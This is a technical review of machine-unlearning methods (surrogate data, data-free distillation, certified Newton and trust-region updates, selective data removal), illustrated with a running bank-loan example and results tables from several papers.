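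To test structured removal, they deleted one whole class from CIFAR-10, using a mixed-linear network to keep the loss convex. The surrogate update left an accuracy of 5.1% on the deleted class and 93.5% on the retained images, compared with 4.2% and 93.2% using the original Hessian. A retrained network should score about zero on a class it has never seen, so the Newton step doesn't quite remove the class's influence even with the original Hessian, and the surrogate adds little to the error.

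### A random sample of the real data

Even a small random sample of the retained data is more useful than a large surrogate. If the bank finds a random sample of 100 of its 880 remaining loans, about 61 will be in town, give or take five. Multiplying by 8.8 gives an estimate of roughly 497 to 583 remaining town loans. The corrected default rate is then typically between 10.3% and 11.8% in town and between 15.9% and 19.0% in the country. The neighbour's 1,000 loans gave 10.2% and 19.2%, just outside these ranges. A larger random sample would bring the estimates closer to the true rates, but a million loans from the same neighbour would give the same two figures, because adding surrogate data does not make it more similar to the retained data.

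The estimator of Xie and colleagues takes its Hessian from such a sample. Let s be the number of sampled examples, n_r the number of retained ones, X_s and X_f the tables of inputs for the sample and the forget set, and y_f the forgotten labels. For squared loss, the updated parameters are

ŵ = w* − (s/n_r) · (X_sᵀX_s)⁻¹ · X_fᵀ(y_f − X_f w*).

The last factor contains the old model's errors on the forgotten examples, and the factors before it are the inverse of the scaled-up Hessian. For other losses, gradient descent can find the parameters w at which

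(n_r/s) · [∇L_s(w) − ∇L_s(w*)] = ∇L_f(w*),

where L_s is the total loss on the sample. This avoids computing a Hessian.

The table compares this with other uses of the same information by giving the order of each method's error in estimating the best parameters for the retained distribution. Here d is the number of parameters, n is the size of the full training set, and q is the forget fraction times the distance between the best parameters for the retained data and those for the forgotten data. So q measures how far the forgotten data shifted the old model's parameters away from the best ones for the retained data. The last column evaluates each order for one of the paper's simulations, with 20,000 retained examples, 1,000 forgotten ones, a sample of 4,000, 50 parameters and a distance of 2. These values are only a rough guide because they omit constant factors.

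| Method | Order of the error | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on all retained data | √(d/n_r) | 0.05 |
| Keep the old model | √(d/n) + q | 0.14 |
| Train on the sample alone | √(d/s) | 0.11 |
| Fine-tune the old model on the sample | the smaller of the previous two | 0.11 |
| Xie and colleagues | √(d/n_r) + q · √(d/s) | 0.06 |

Fine-tuning does no better than the sample alone because it ignores the forget set. GradDiff, a popular method for language models, uses the forget set by raising the loss on it while lowering the loss on the sample. But its objective doesn't tie the result to the old model, so even with the best tuning, its guarantee is no better than that of training on the sample. In the simulations, its errors were almost the same as those of the sample alone, while the estimator of Xie and colleagues came close to retraining.

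The estimator loses its advantage when q is well above 1, because the old model is then so inaccurate that correcting it works less well than starting again. Xie and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective that rewards a good fit to the sample. This replaces q in the error with the smaller of q and 1, and extends their optimality result to any q.

They also derive confidence intervals for the updated parameters. The intervals require the sample's labels, unlike the update itself. In the simulation above, the average standard deviation for one coefficient was 0.0075, compared with 0.0159 from the sample alone. Retraining on all 20,000 examples should give about 0.0071. Across the settings, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.5% to 96.0% of the time.

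On real data, they predicted the ratings of Yelp reviews from word counts and removed the shortest and longest tenth of the reviews, which made up 23% of the training data. With a tenth of the retained reviews, the estimator's prediction error was close to that of retraining. The estimator took 0.25 seconds and retraining took 0.44, so for a model this simple the benefit is needing less data rather than speed.

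A second test used UK Biobank records to predict the length of hospital stays, with stays of more than 38 days removed. With the old model and a tenth of the retained records, the estimated effect of having an operation was 0.158 ± 0.029 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a stay about 44% longer. The same records without the old model gave 0.181 ± 0.078. Getting the narrower interval without the old model would take about seven times as many records.

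This estimator has no certificate, because Xie and colleagues want to correct the bias that outliers cause and do not require the result to be indistinguishable from a retrained model. A developer who needed that guarantee could add noise in proportion to the error, as Basaran and colleagues do, and would not have to estimate a distance between datasets. But the error rate contains an unspecified constant, so the developer would first have to derive a numerical bound on the error.

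## Generating stand-in data from the trained model

A company that has lost its data and can't find a similar dataset still has the trained model. If the model is a generator, it can produce new examples that roughly follow the original distribution. A classifier only produces labels, so researchers use *model inversion*, which starts with random pixels and adjusts them until the classifier responds in a chosen way. Basaran and colleagues also drew inputs from a classifier, but only to measure a distance. Other methods train on the generated inputs in place of the missing data.

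### Noise that a classifier recognises

In 2022, Chundawat and colleagues proposed two methods for their zero-shot setting, which allows no real examples at all. The first works as follows:

1. Keep the network fixed and start with random pixels for every class.
2. For the class to be removed, adjust the pixels to raise the network's loss on that label.
3. For each remaining class, adjust the pixels to lower the loss, so that the network assigns the label confidently.
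4. Train the network on both kinds of noise. As *Jellyfish* (2026) summarises it, the first kind is for forgetting and the second for repair.

The bank's classifier has its lowest loss for the label "repaid" on town borrowers, who repay with a probability of 80%, and its lowest loss for "default" on country borrowers, who default with a probability of 30%. The generated repair data would therefore contain only town loans that were repaid and country loans that defaulted. A model trained on them would learn a default rate of 0% for town borrowers and 100% for country borrowers. High confidence identifies the inputs that best fit a label, but not how common those inputs are or how much real examples of the label vary.

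Foster and colleagues tested this method by trying to make networks trained on CIFAR-100 forget the rocket class. A vision transformer still recognised 94.3% of rockets afterwards, compared with 94.7% before. In VGG16, an older design, accuracy on rockets fell from 77.0% to 24.3%, but accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 66.3% to 26.9%.

### Gated distillation

The second method, gated knowledge transfer, trains a new network from scratch to imitate the old one:

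1. A generator turns random numbers into images.
2. A filter discards every image to which the old network gives the removed class a probability of 1% or more.
3. The new network learns to reproduce the old network's probabilities on the images that remain.
4. The generator learns to make images on which the two networks disagree, and the cycle repeats.

Because the old network supplies probabilities instead of a single label, the mix of images matters less. In the bank's case, the new model would learn a default rate of 20% for town borrowers and 30% for country borrowers, however many of each were generated. But the generated inputs still have to cover everything the model will be used on, and the generator's objective rewards only disagreement. Foster and colleagues point out that a single challenging image would be enough to satisfy it.

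*Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the filter makes the problem worse. The new network never learns the removed class, so it gives that class a low probability on every image. If the old network gives an image a 90% probability of being in the removed class and the new one gives it 1%, this difference adds about 4 to the KL divergence between them. The generator therefore makes more and more images of the removed class, and the filter discards them. In one run on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, sevens made up 10% of the generated images without the filter and 45% with it. The filter rejected 78% of all the images, including many that the old network classified as other digits.

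A looser filter, which discards only the images that the old network classified as the removed digit, doesn't work either. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, a small convolutional network, AllCNN, still learned to recognise that digit 90.3% of the time. It could learn the digit from the probabilities that the old network assigned to that digit on images of other digits.

Their own method, ISPF, changes the generator's objective to reward disagreement about the retained classes but penalise it for the removed class. It also keeps every image and corrects the old network's outputs instead. It lowers the removed class's logit to the smallest logit of any class and adds the difference in equal parts to the logits of the remaining classes. Those classes keep their proportions, as in proportional rescaling, but the removed class keeps a small probability. For the picture with probabilities of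 0.70 for cat, 0.18 for dog and 0.12 for car, the new target is about 0.14 for cat, 0.51 for dog and 0.34 for car.

The table shows test accuracy on the retained classes. Gated distillation, ISPF and retraining all reduced accuracy on the removed classes to zero.

| Dataset and network | Retrained | Distillation, nothing removed | Gated distillation | ISPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AllCNN | 94.1% | 91.4% | 55.2% | 92.7% |
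| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 91.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 91.4% | 84.9% | 57.6% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.4% | 83.3% | 58.1% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100, one class removed | 70.4% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ten classes removed | 70.1% | 61.8% | 49.9% | 62.6% |

Distillation with nothing removed is about 3 to 9 points less accurate than retraining, and this loss must come from training on generated images. ISPF is at least as accurate as this distillation, so removing a class adds almost no error. It is still 1.5 to 9 points less accurate than retraining because it uses stand-in data, and the gap is larger for CIFAR's varied photographs than for house numbers.

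Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly each network could relearn the removed class. On CIFAR-10, AllCNN needed 89% as many steps as a retrained network, but ResNet-18 needed only 28%. The new network started from random parameters, so any traces of the removed class must have reached it through the old network's outputs.

### Matching saved statistics

Batch-normalisation layers store means and variances computed from the real training data. Suppose the bank's network normalises an input that is 0 for a town borrower and 1 for a country borrower, and the stored mean is 0.4. Then 40% of the borrowers in the training data are country borrowers, a share that the classifier's outputs do not reveal. With several such inputs, the means give the share of each characteristic but not how the characteristics combine, so very different groups of borrowers could have the same means.

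In 2022, Yoon and colleagues used these statistics to train a generator. Its images also had to be smooth and varied, and the network had to label them confidently and give them the same labels after rotation or cropping. Some images had to resemble the few available examples of the data to be removed. Yoon and colleagues discarded images with uncertain or unstable labels and set aside those close to the removed examples in the network's feature space. They then fine-tuned the network on the rest, sometimes adding the set-aside images with new labels.

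In one test, every seven with a crossbar was labelled as a two in the training set. Given 3% of these images and the correct label, the method raised accuracy on crossed sevens from 0% to 100% and kept accuracy on the other digits at 99.3%. Without the stored statistics, accuracy on the other digits was 95.7%.

The method had more difficulty with colour photographs. After removing trucks from CIFAR-10, it scored 86.4% on the remaining classes, compared with 92.9% for retraining. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the gap may be partly due to the quality and diversity of the generated images. Discarding images that the classifier is uncertain about also reduces diversity. For example, the bank's classifier has an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.50 for town borrowers and 0.61 for country borrowers, so discarding records with entropy above 0.55 would remove every country borrower from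 the generated file.

*CovarNav*, from 2023, has the whole forget set and uses generated images only to limit the damage from unlearning. It first generates 100 images for each remaining class. It then fine-tunes the network to give each forgotten image its most likely wrong label, but removes the part of every update that would change how the network responds to the generated images. If X contains a layer's inputs for those images, a change ΔW in the layer's weights must satisfy

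ΔW · X = 0.

The condition is the same whether a pattern occurs in one image or a thousand, so the generated images need to include the right patterns but don't have to match how often each one occurs. An approximate version of the condition, which ignores weak patterns, does depend somewhat on frequency.

On CIFAR-10, test accuracy on the remaining classes was 89.0% with 900 generated images and 88.8% with 45,000 real ones. *CovarNav* takes this as evidence that the generated images represent the training data well enough, but the same relabelling without protection also scored 89.0%, so the images made little difference to accuracy in this test. They made more difference on a dataset of ten people's faces, where accuracy was 81.0% with them and 77.9% without. There, the protection preserved accuracy but did not bring the network closer to the retrained one, which scored 76.7%.

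*CovarNav* also uses the wrong statistics, because it generates images of only the remaining classes but matches them to means from the full training set. If the bank deleted half its country loans, the stored mean would still be 0.4, but the retained loans' mean would be 0.25. The earlier subtraction corrects this: (0.4 − 0.2 × 1)/0.8 = 0.25. Yoon and colleagues avoid the problem by imitating the full training set and then removing the images that resemble the forget set.

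### When the forget set is missing

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access*, consider a company that has already deleted the forget set but still has 5% to 20% of the images from each remaining class. Their method, GFOES, generates images to replace the forget set. It labels them with the removed class and trains the generator to meet two conditions:

- The old network has a high loss on the generated images.
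- After a training step on the generated and real images together, the network still has a low loss on the real ones.

GFOES then fine-tunes the network on both kinds of image at a high learning rate, and afterwards on the real images alone at a low one.

Song and colleagues make the generated images unlike the real forget set, so that the network learns to associate the removed class with irrelevant patterns. The network can then no longer recognise the class, but a network retrained without the forget set would not have learned that association.

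| One class removed | Original network | GFOES, 5% of data | GFOES, 20% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.2% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

These accuracies are for the retained classes. Accuracy on the removed class was zero in every GFOES run. The results do not show how far GFOES is from proper retraining, because the paper's "Retrain" baseline was trained on only the same small sample. That baseline scored 47.2% with 5% of CIFAR-10. The original network is a better comparison, since removing one class should have little effect on accuracy for the others.

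The generated images helped. Training without them, on a tenth of the real images and with the same two learning rates, left 11.3% accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class and reduced accuracy on the others to 77.2%. But UNSIR, an earlier method that also combines noise with retained images, reached 84.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data, close to GFOES, and took 27 seconds compared with 620 for GFOES. Song and colleagues object that the removed class still formed a separate cluster in UNSIR's features. Gated distillation took 14,761 seconds, longer than training on the small sample from scratch.

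### Why whole classes are easier

| Method | Data available | What determines the generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | None | Confidence in each label |
| Gated distillation and ISPF | None | Disagreement between the old and new networks |
| Yoon and colleagues | A few forgotten examples | Confidence, stable labels and saved statistics |
| *CovarNav* | The forget set | Confidence and saved statistics, with equal numbers per class |
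| GFOES | A few retained examples | High loss on the removed class's label |

None of these rules requires the examples to follow p_r. The saved statistics come closest, but they describe p and only in part.

This matters less when removing a whole class, because the correction (dividing by 1 − p(c | x)) uses only the old classifier's outputs. A new network can learn the corrected outputs from any images that cover the retained classes well, whatever their frequencies. The class name is also enough to identify what to remove.

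Neither advantage applies when the records to be deleted are scattered rather than a whole class. When the bank had to delete 60 defaulted town loans, the new default rate depended on how many other town loans it had. The number of town loans in a generated file would depend on the generator's settings, not on the bank's records. A class filter can't single out such records either, and Foster and colleagues note that both methods of Chundawat and colleagues can remove only entire classes.

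Yoon and colleagues can remove a smaller group because they have examples of it, but the result is less predictable. They also removed crossed sevens from a network trained on correctly labelled digits. The network recognised 98.5% of crossed sevens before unlearning. A network retrained without them still recognised 74.5%, because it had learned from ordinary sevens. When the unlearning method had all the crossed sevens, accuracy on them fell to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 20 points over five runs. When it had only 3% of them, accuracy fell to 90.8%.

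### Acting directly on the removed data

Some methods use the forget set without trying to estimate the retained data. JiT, the 2024 method of Foster and colleagues, adds random noise ξ to each forgotten example x and minimises the average of

‖f(x) − f(x + ξ)‖ / ‖ξ‖,

where f(x) is the network's output. This makes the output change more slowly around x. The reasoning is that a network's output around a typical example is already smooth, so JiT has little to change there. An unusual example that the network had to memorise is more likely to lie close to a class boundary, and smoothing pulls that boundary towards it.

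JiT did less damage than the earlier noise and distillation methods, but did not reliably remove a class. After JiT was used to remove the rocket class from models trained on CIFAR-100, the vision transformer scored 87.5% on the other classes, compared with 90.1% for retraining, but still recognised 51.9% of rockets. VGG16 recognised 14.2%. Foster and colleagues also used JiT to remove 100 random CIFAR-10 images from a VGG16. This moved the network further from the retrained one, as measured by a membership inference attack, which identified 78.9% of those images as training data in the retrained network, 70.1% in the original and 64.2% after JiT.

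Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, start from how strongly each logit responds to small changes in an image. They argue that training on an image makes the logit of its correct class more sensitive to that image, and they found that this sensitivity rises well above that of the other logits. Their method, MU-Mis, reverses the difference by minimising the average over the forget set of

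‖∇ₓ f_c(x)‖² − ‖∇ₓ f_c′(x)‖²,

where c is the correct class and c′ another class, usually drawn at random each time. The sensitivity of the other classes first falls and then recovers, and the method stops when it reaches a chosen multiple of its original value.

The next table gives the difference in accuracy from a retrained ResNet-18, in percentage points, averaged over the removed, retained and test sets. The CIFAR-20 network sorts CIFAR-100's images into 20 broader groups, and the removed images of rockets or seascapes make up only part of a group.

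| Data removed | No unlearning | JiT | MU-Mis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-100 class | 26.8 | 8.3 | 0.07 |
| One Tiny ImageNet class | 21.0 | 7.8 | 0.15 |
| Rockets in CIFAR-20 | 26.5 | 17.5 | 0.49 |
| Seascapes in CIFAR-20 | 5.9 | 46.8 | 0.20 |
| Random 10% of CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Random 10% of SVHN | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 3,000 CIFAR-10 images with high, medium and low memorisation | 12.2 | – | 19.9 |

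The comparison is somewhat unfair to JiT, which does not suit networks with batch normalisation. Cheng and colleagues also tested VGG16, where JiT's gap was 3.2 points and MU-Mis's was 0.3.

When forgetting whole classes, MU-Mis matches the retrained network's accuracy almost exactly without estimating any distribution, which fits the label-shift formula. It took 30 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with about two hours for retraining. The accuracy gap was larger, at 2.7 points, on a vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet.

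The results for parts of a group are more surprising, because the right answer depends on the retained data. The retrained network still put 80.9% of seascapes in the right group but only 2.7% of rockets. After MU-Mis, the figures were 81.0% and 2.9%. But Cheng and colleagues used a stopping multiple of 0.93 for seascapes and 3.0 for rockets, along with different learning rates. If they chose these settings by comparison with the retrained network, the settings carried information about the retained data. A company without a retrained network would not know whether to aim for 81% or 3%.

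By this measure, MU-Mis did worse than no unlearning for random and memorised images. In the last test, it brought predictions on the removed images closer to the retrained network's, reducing the KL divergence from 2.71 to 0.65, but test accuracy fell from 85.1% to 57.4%, compared with 84.5% for the retrained network. Cheng and colleagues found that images of the same class have very similar gradients, so an update that suppresses one image also suppresses retained images like it.

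## How the size of the shift affects cost and guarantees

MU-Mis did better at removing whole classes, which shifts the distribution a great deal, than at removing random images, which barely shifts it. But certified methods that start from the old parameters do better when the shift is small, because a larger shift usually puts the retrained parameters further from the old ones.

If the bank deletes 60 of its 400 country loans at random, about 18 will be defaults, and the default rate among the rest typically stays within a percentage point of 30%. If all 60 are defaults, the rate falls to 17.6%. This difference is reflected in the sum of the deleted loans' gradients. With the logistic loss, the usual one for classifiers, each default contributes −0.7 to the sum and each repaid loan contributes 0.3. In a random removal these mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 3, positive or negative,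 but 60 defaults add up to −42. In general, the sum grows with the square root of the number of deletions when they are random, and in direct proportion to that number when the gradients all point in the same direction.

### Bounds for two kinds of forget set

Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, work out how many examples a certified method can remove and how long this takes. They measure a model's error as its expected loss on a population D, minus the lowest loss any parameters could achieve there. They consider the worst case for two kinds of forget set:

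- *In-distribution:* all n training examples come from D, and an adversary chooses any m of them for removal.
- *Out-of-distribution:* the n − m retained examples come from D, but the removed ones can be anything.

In-distribution removal therefore need not be random. The bank's deletion of defaults counts as in-distribution if the bank still wants good predictions for its original population of borrowers. In the out-of-distribution case, D is the post-removal distribution, which is the usual target in the distribution-shift view.

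Their basic algorithm is simple:

1. Train until the parameters are very close to the minimum of the loss on the full training set.
2. When a deletion request arrives, start from those parameters and run gradient descent on the retain set until they are equally close to the new minimum.
3. Add Gaussian noise.

Let η be the error that the operator will tolerate, d the number of parameters, L the largest curvature of the loss, and ε the strength of the certificate, which limits the Rényi divergence (another measure of how far apart two distributions are). Both rounds of training must end within a squared distance of ηε/(4Ld) from the minimum, and the noise has variance η/(2Ld) in each parameter. This variance does not depend on which data are removed, so a larger shift lengthens training but does not reduce accuracy. Basaran and colleagues take only one step, so their noise must be large enough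 to cover all the remaining error.

For in-distribution removals, the algorithm can delete a number of examples of order n√η. This limit comes from retraining itself, because in the worst case removing a fraction γ of the data moves the minimum by an amount proportional to γ, which raises the loss on D in proportion to γ². With η = 0.01, the limit is about 10% of the data, ignoring constants, regardless of the number of parameters. For 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, the earlier guarantee for a Newton step allows about 1%. Another option is to train with differential privacy, which limits every example's influence from the start, and then ignore deletion requests, but this allows about 0.1%.

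The time for unlearning is of order

n · d · ln(1 + (d/(ηε)) · distance²),

where the distance is between the old minimum and the new one. Training from scratch takes the same form, with the distance measured from the starting parameters. If no single example's gradient is longer than R, the distance is at most of order Rγ. The table uses d = 1,000, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and R = 1, and assumes that training starts 10 units from the minimum. The last row drops the limit on gradients.

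| Removed data | Distance | Unlearning time relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the examples | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 43% |
| One extreme outlier | 1,000 | 157% |

These are comparisons of bounds without their constants, so they are only a rough guide.

### When one example costs more than retraining

Deleting an outlier can make the old model a worse starting point than a fresh one, even when the model is just a mean. Suppose 999 values have a mean of 10 and one more value is 1,000,010. The mean of all 1,000 is 1,010. After the outlier is deleted, the correct mean is 10, so an unlearner that starts from the old model is 1,000 away, while one that starts fresh at zero is 10 away. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for a squared-error loss like this one, a single example can create any distance between the old model and the correct one, whatever the retain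 set.

For a mean, one gradient step of the right length still corrects the error. When the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others, gradient descent needs more steps the further it starts from the minimum. An operator could limit the extra steps by starting from either the old parameters or a fresh initialization, whichever has the lower loss on the retained data, but starting from a fresh initialization is retraining. Someone could deliberately cause this extra computation by planting an outlier and later requesting its deletion. Marchant and colleagues have demonstrated attacks that slow down certified unlearning in this way.

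The remedy that Allouah and colleagues propose changes the original training. At every step, the algorithm computes each example's gradient separately. For each parameter, it drops the m largest and m smallest values and averages the rest. In the example of the mean, dropping one value at each end discards the outlier, and the trained model starts out near 10. Unlearning then proceeds as before, with gradient descent on the retain set and noise at the end, and takes time of order

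n · d · ln(1 + (d/(ηε)) · γ · E),

where E is the average squared gradient of the retained examples at their own minimum. This depends on how many examples leave but not on what they contain, and E is small when the model fits the retained data closely.

Both algorithms were tested on linear regression with 1,000 training examples. The removed set was either a single example, 10% of the data or 45% of the data, and each removed example had 1,000 added to its label. The basic algorithm took up to ten times as many steps as the robust one, both in this test and on a dataset of Californian house prices.

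The theory supports smaller removals than those tested in the experiments. As printed, the theorem covers removals of up to a third of the data, or less if the curvature varies widely between directions. When the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, the stated limit is 27%, but one step of the proof holds only up to about 0.4%. The experiments suggest that the method still works for removals much larger than the proof covers.

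With robust training, the model may also learn less about small groups with unusual data, even before anyone asks for a deletion, because the trimming can't distinguish a corrupted record from a rare but valid one. The operator also has to choose m in advance. Both algorithms run gradient descent on the retain set, so neither helps an organisation that has lost its data.

### Repeated Newton steps

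The Newton update was exact for the bank's squared-error model, but with logistic loss it is approximate, and the error depends on how far the parameters have to move. Deleting 60 of the 120 country defaults should lower the default rate from 30% to 17.6%, and one Newton step gives 19.2%. Deleting 108 of them should lower it to 4.1%, but one step gives 11.1%. In log-odds, the correct change is 3.3 times as large in the second case, and the error is about ten times as large.

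*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* gives the general rule. A full Newton step ignores a remainder in the gradient of up to

(ρ/2) · ‖w_r − w*‖²,

where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes between the old parameters w* and the retrained ones w_r. If the distance doubles, the possible error quadruples, and the noise needed for a certificate grows with it.

The paper says that existing certified methods assume independent deletions, but their proofs generally don't need this assumption. For example, the bound of Guo and colleagues holds whichever example is removed. Such certificates remain valid for structured removals, but they require more noise to cover a worst case in which the parameters move a long way.

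Taking more Newton steps can correct the estimate, but it can also fail badly. For the bank's removal of 108 defaults, the second, third and fourth steps give 5.8%, 4.3% and 4.1%. Suppose another bank has 1,000 loans, of which 20 defaulted, and deletes 900 of the repaid ones. The default rate should rise from 2% to 20%. Because the logistic loss has little curvature at 2%, the first Newton step is far too long and gives 99.5%, and the next overshoots even further in the other direction. Limiting each step to a change of at most 1 in the log-odds gives successive estimates of 5.3%, 13.1%, 21.7% and 20.0%.

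Such a limit is called a *trust region*, the area around the current parameters in which the quadratic approximation is reliable enough to use. At each step, the method:

1. Finds the best step within the current radius, using the gradient and Hessian of the retained loss.
2. Compares the actual fall in the loss with the predicted fall.
3. Accepts the step if the actual fall is at least 10% of the predicted one. Otherwise it rejects the step and halves the radius.
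4. Doubles the radius if the actual fall is at least 90% of the predicted one.

The method also caps the radius at ‖g‖/L, where g is the current gradient and L is now an upper bound on the curvature near the current parameters. A full Newton step is always at least this long, so the cap always applies, and no step is longer than a gradient step with step size 1/L. This makes the method safe but slow to converge. With the 10% acceptance threshold, each step multiplies the bound on the distance to the retrained parameters by at least √0.9. After the ten steps used for CIFAR-10, the bound is still at least 59% of its initial value. The measured improvement is therefore much larger than the certificate guarantees.

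In the experiments, the deletions came mainly from two classes. Removing 8,000 images from CIFAR-10 produced a shift with a KL divergence of 0.104, roughly what would result from deleting four-fifths of two classes. The table gives the running time and the gap, in percentage points, between each unlearned model's F1 score (here the same as accuracy) and that of a retrained model.

| Dataset and network | Gap, one damped Newton step | Gap, trust region | Time, one step | Time, trust region |
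|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 4.18 | 1.37 | 14 s | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 9.28 | 3.15 | 48 s | 158 s |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 11.20 | 4.09 | 105 s | 355 s |

The trust region's gap to the retrained model was about a third as large as the single step's in each case, but it took a little over three times as long to compute. Part of its 6.1-point advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from the baselines, because the retrained model used for the single step scored 1.6 points higher than the one used for the trust region. Comparing the unlearned models directly reduces the advantage to 4.5 points.

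The experiments also show the gap widening as the shift grows, but they increase the shift by deleting more images from the same classes, so the wider gap could be partly or wholly due to the number of deletions. The appendix addresses this with random removals of 1,000 to 10,000 images and reports that the gap changed by less than 0.00001%. Accuracy on 10,000 test images can only change in steps of 0.01%, so this figure probably refers to the KL divergence, the only result in the accompanying table.

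### How much data to remove

So far the forget set has been fixed, and the size of the shift has followed from it. A developer who wants to remove a whole domain can instead choose the size of the shift and ask which examples to delete. Three of the four researchers behind the bounds above study this in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*. Its two conditions, KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε, keep the edited distribution p far from the unwanted p₁ and close to the wanted p₂. (This ε limits collateral damage and has nothing to do with privacy.)

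When all three distributions are bell curves of the same width, the smallest possible ε for a given α is

ε = (√α − √K)², where K = KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) and α is at least K.

Suppose p₁ has a mean of 0, p₂ has a mean of 2 and both have a standard deviation of 1, so K = 2. Setting p equal to p₂ gives α = 2 and ε = 0. To reach α = 3, the mean of p has to move to about 2.45, which raises ε to 0.1.

Deleting unwanted examples can't normally take p that far, because p₂ is what remains once they are all gone. Going further would mean deleting some of the wanted examples that most resemble the unwanted ones. The formula describes which distributions exist, so it can include some that a deletion procedure can't reach. Pandey analyses random deletion and the selective method described below, and finds that both fall short of the theoretical limit.

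The two conditions also bound the loss of a model trained on p. Its average log-loss is at most ε above the best possible on wanted data and at least α − δ above the best possible on unwanted data, where δ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. A large α does not ensure that a classifier forgets anything, because δ can be equally large. When the bank deletes half of its country loans, for example, only the mix of inputs changes, so δ equals α and the lower bound is zero. Zero is correct here because the best prediction for a country borrower hasn't changed.

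### Choosing which examples to delete

The paper's selective method computes the mean of the wanted data and deletes the unwanted examples furthest from it. The next table gives the expected number of deletions needed to reach half the value of α that full deletion would give. The example uses 1,000 unwanted and 1,000 wanted values from two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model learns only the mean of the remaining values.

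| Distance between the two means | Random deletion | Furthest from the wanted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 586 | 132 |
| 2 | 586 | 330 |
| 5 | 586 | 473 |

Selection helps most when the distributions are close, because some unwanted values then lie far out on the side away from the wanted values and shift the mean much more than the rest. The advantage was similar in the paper's own simulation, where random deletion needed about five times as many removals when the means were 0.5 apart. But after 132 deletions, 868 unwanted values remain in the data. A model that learns only the mean changes as intended, while a more flexible model could still learn from all the remaining unwanted values.

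Real data confirm that the advantage is smaller for ordinary classifiers:

- **Profane comments.** Profane comments made up 8.6% of a dataset of online comments. Bringing a classifier's recall on them down from 0.88 to about 0.7 required random deletion of 95% of them. The best selective rule, which compares each comment's distance from the wanted and unwanted averages, needed about 16% fewer deletions.
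- **Spam messages.** The same rule brought recall down to 0.60 after deleting 70% of the spam, compared with 90% for random deletion.
- **Cat pictures.** A similar rule halved a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on cats by deleting half of the cat pictures. Random deletion needed 1.6 times as many.

The version presented at ICLR in 2026 reports that selective removal deletes 15% to 82% less data than full removal. The highest figure comes from synthetic data, and the range for real data is 15% to 50%. Full removal eliminates the domain from the training set, while selective removal aims for effects such as halving accuracy, so these figures compare methods with different outcomes. Random deletion is a fairer comparison because it could also halve accuracy on cats without removing every cat picture. Neither selective nor random deletion satisfies an erasure request or a court order, which covers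 all the specified records, however little influence some of them have.

### Ranking by the density ratio

Distance from the wanted mean is a crude way to choose which examples to delete. In the synthetic example with means of 0 and 0.5, deleting by distance removes some unwanted values above 2.2, even though they pull the mean in the desired direction. The ratio p₁/p₂ is highest for the lowest values, so deleting in order of the ratio removes only those, and 98 deletions are enough, compared with 132 when deleting by distance.

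Mohanty and colleagues prove that this ranking is the best possible even when the distributions are not Gaussian. Among all ways to delete a fixed share of the unwanted distribution, deleting the examples with the highest ratio gives both the largest KL(p₁ ‖ p) and the smallest KL(p₂ ‖ p). Deleting unwanted examples where wanted ones are also common is less effective because it leaves many similar examples behind. The proof assumes the true ratio is known, but a classifier only estimates it, and the loss from its errors depends on how many examples have ratios close to the cut-off.

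They tested the ranking by fine-tuning language models on a mixture of wanted and unwanted text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The target was to raise perplexity on the unwanted text halfway from the fine-tuned model's level to that of a model trained only on wanted text. The table gives the share of the forget set needed to reach this target for Qwen2.5-7B on newsgroup posts. "Coreset" is a standard way of choosing a small subset that represents a dataset.

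| How the model unlearns | Random | Coreset | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 62% | 64% | 24% |
| NegGrad+ | 61% | 26% | 21% |
| SalUn | 40% | 35% | 36% |

NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the selected examples with ordinary training on the retained ones. The ranking of examples made a large difference when the model was retrained, because a retrained model learns from the examples left in the data. It made almost no difference with SalUn, and Mohanty and colleagues suggest that SalUn removes the topic when given nearly any subset of examples.

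They accepted a result if perplexity on the wanted text stayed below 5.6 times its original value, a limit they describe as ruling out catastrophic damage. A model near that limit would still be much worse at predicting the wanted text, so the figures for the two unlearning methods show how little data could trigger forgetting but may understate how much is needed to do it safely.

### Several unwanted domains

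Pandey replaces the KL conditions with conditions based on a guessing game like the one behind certified unlearning, but using samples of data instead of models. The edited data must be at least as easy to tell from the unwanted data as two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means a apart. It must also be at least as hard to tell from the wanted data as two such curves with means b apart. These conditions imply the KL conditions, with α = a²/2 and ε = b²/2.

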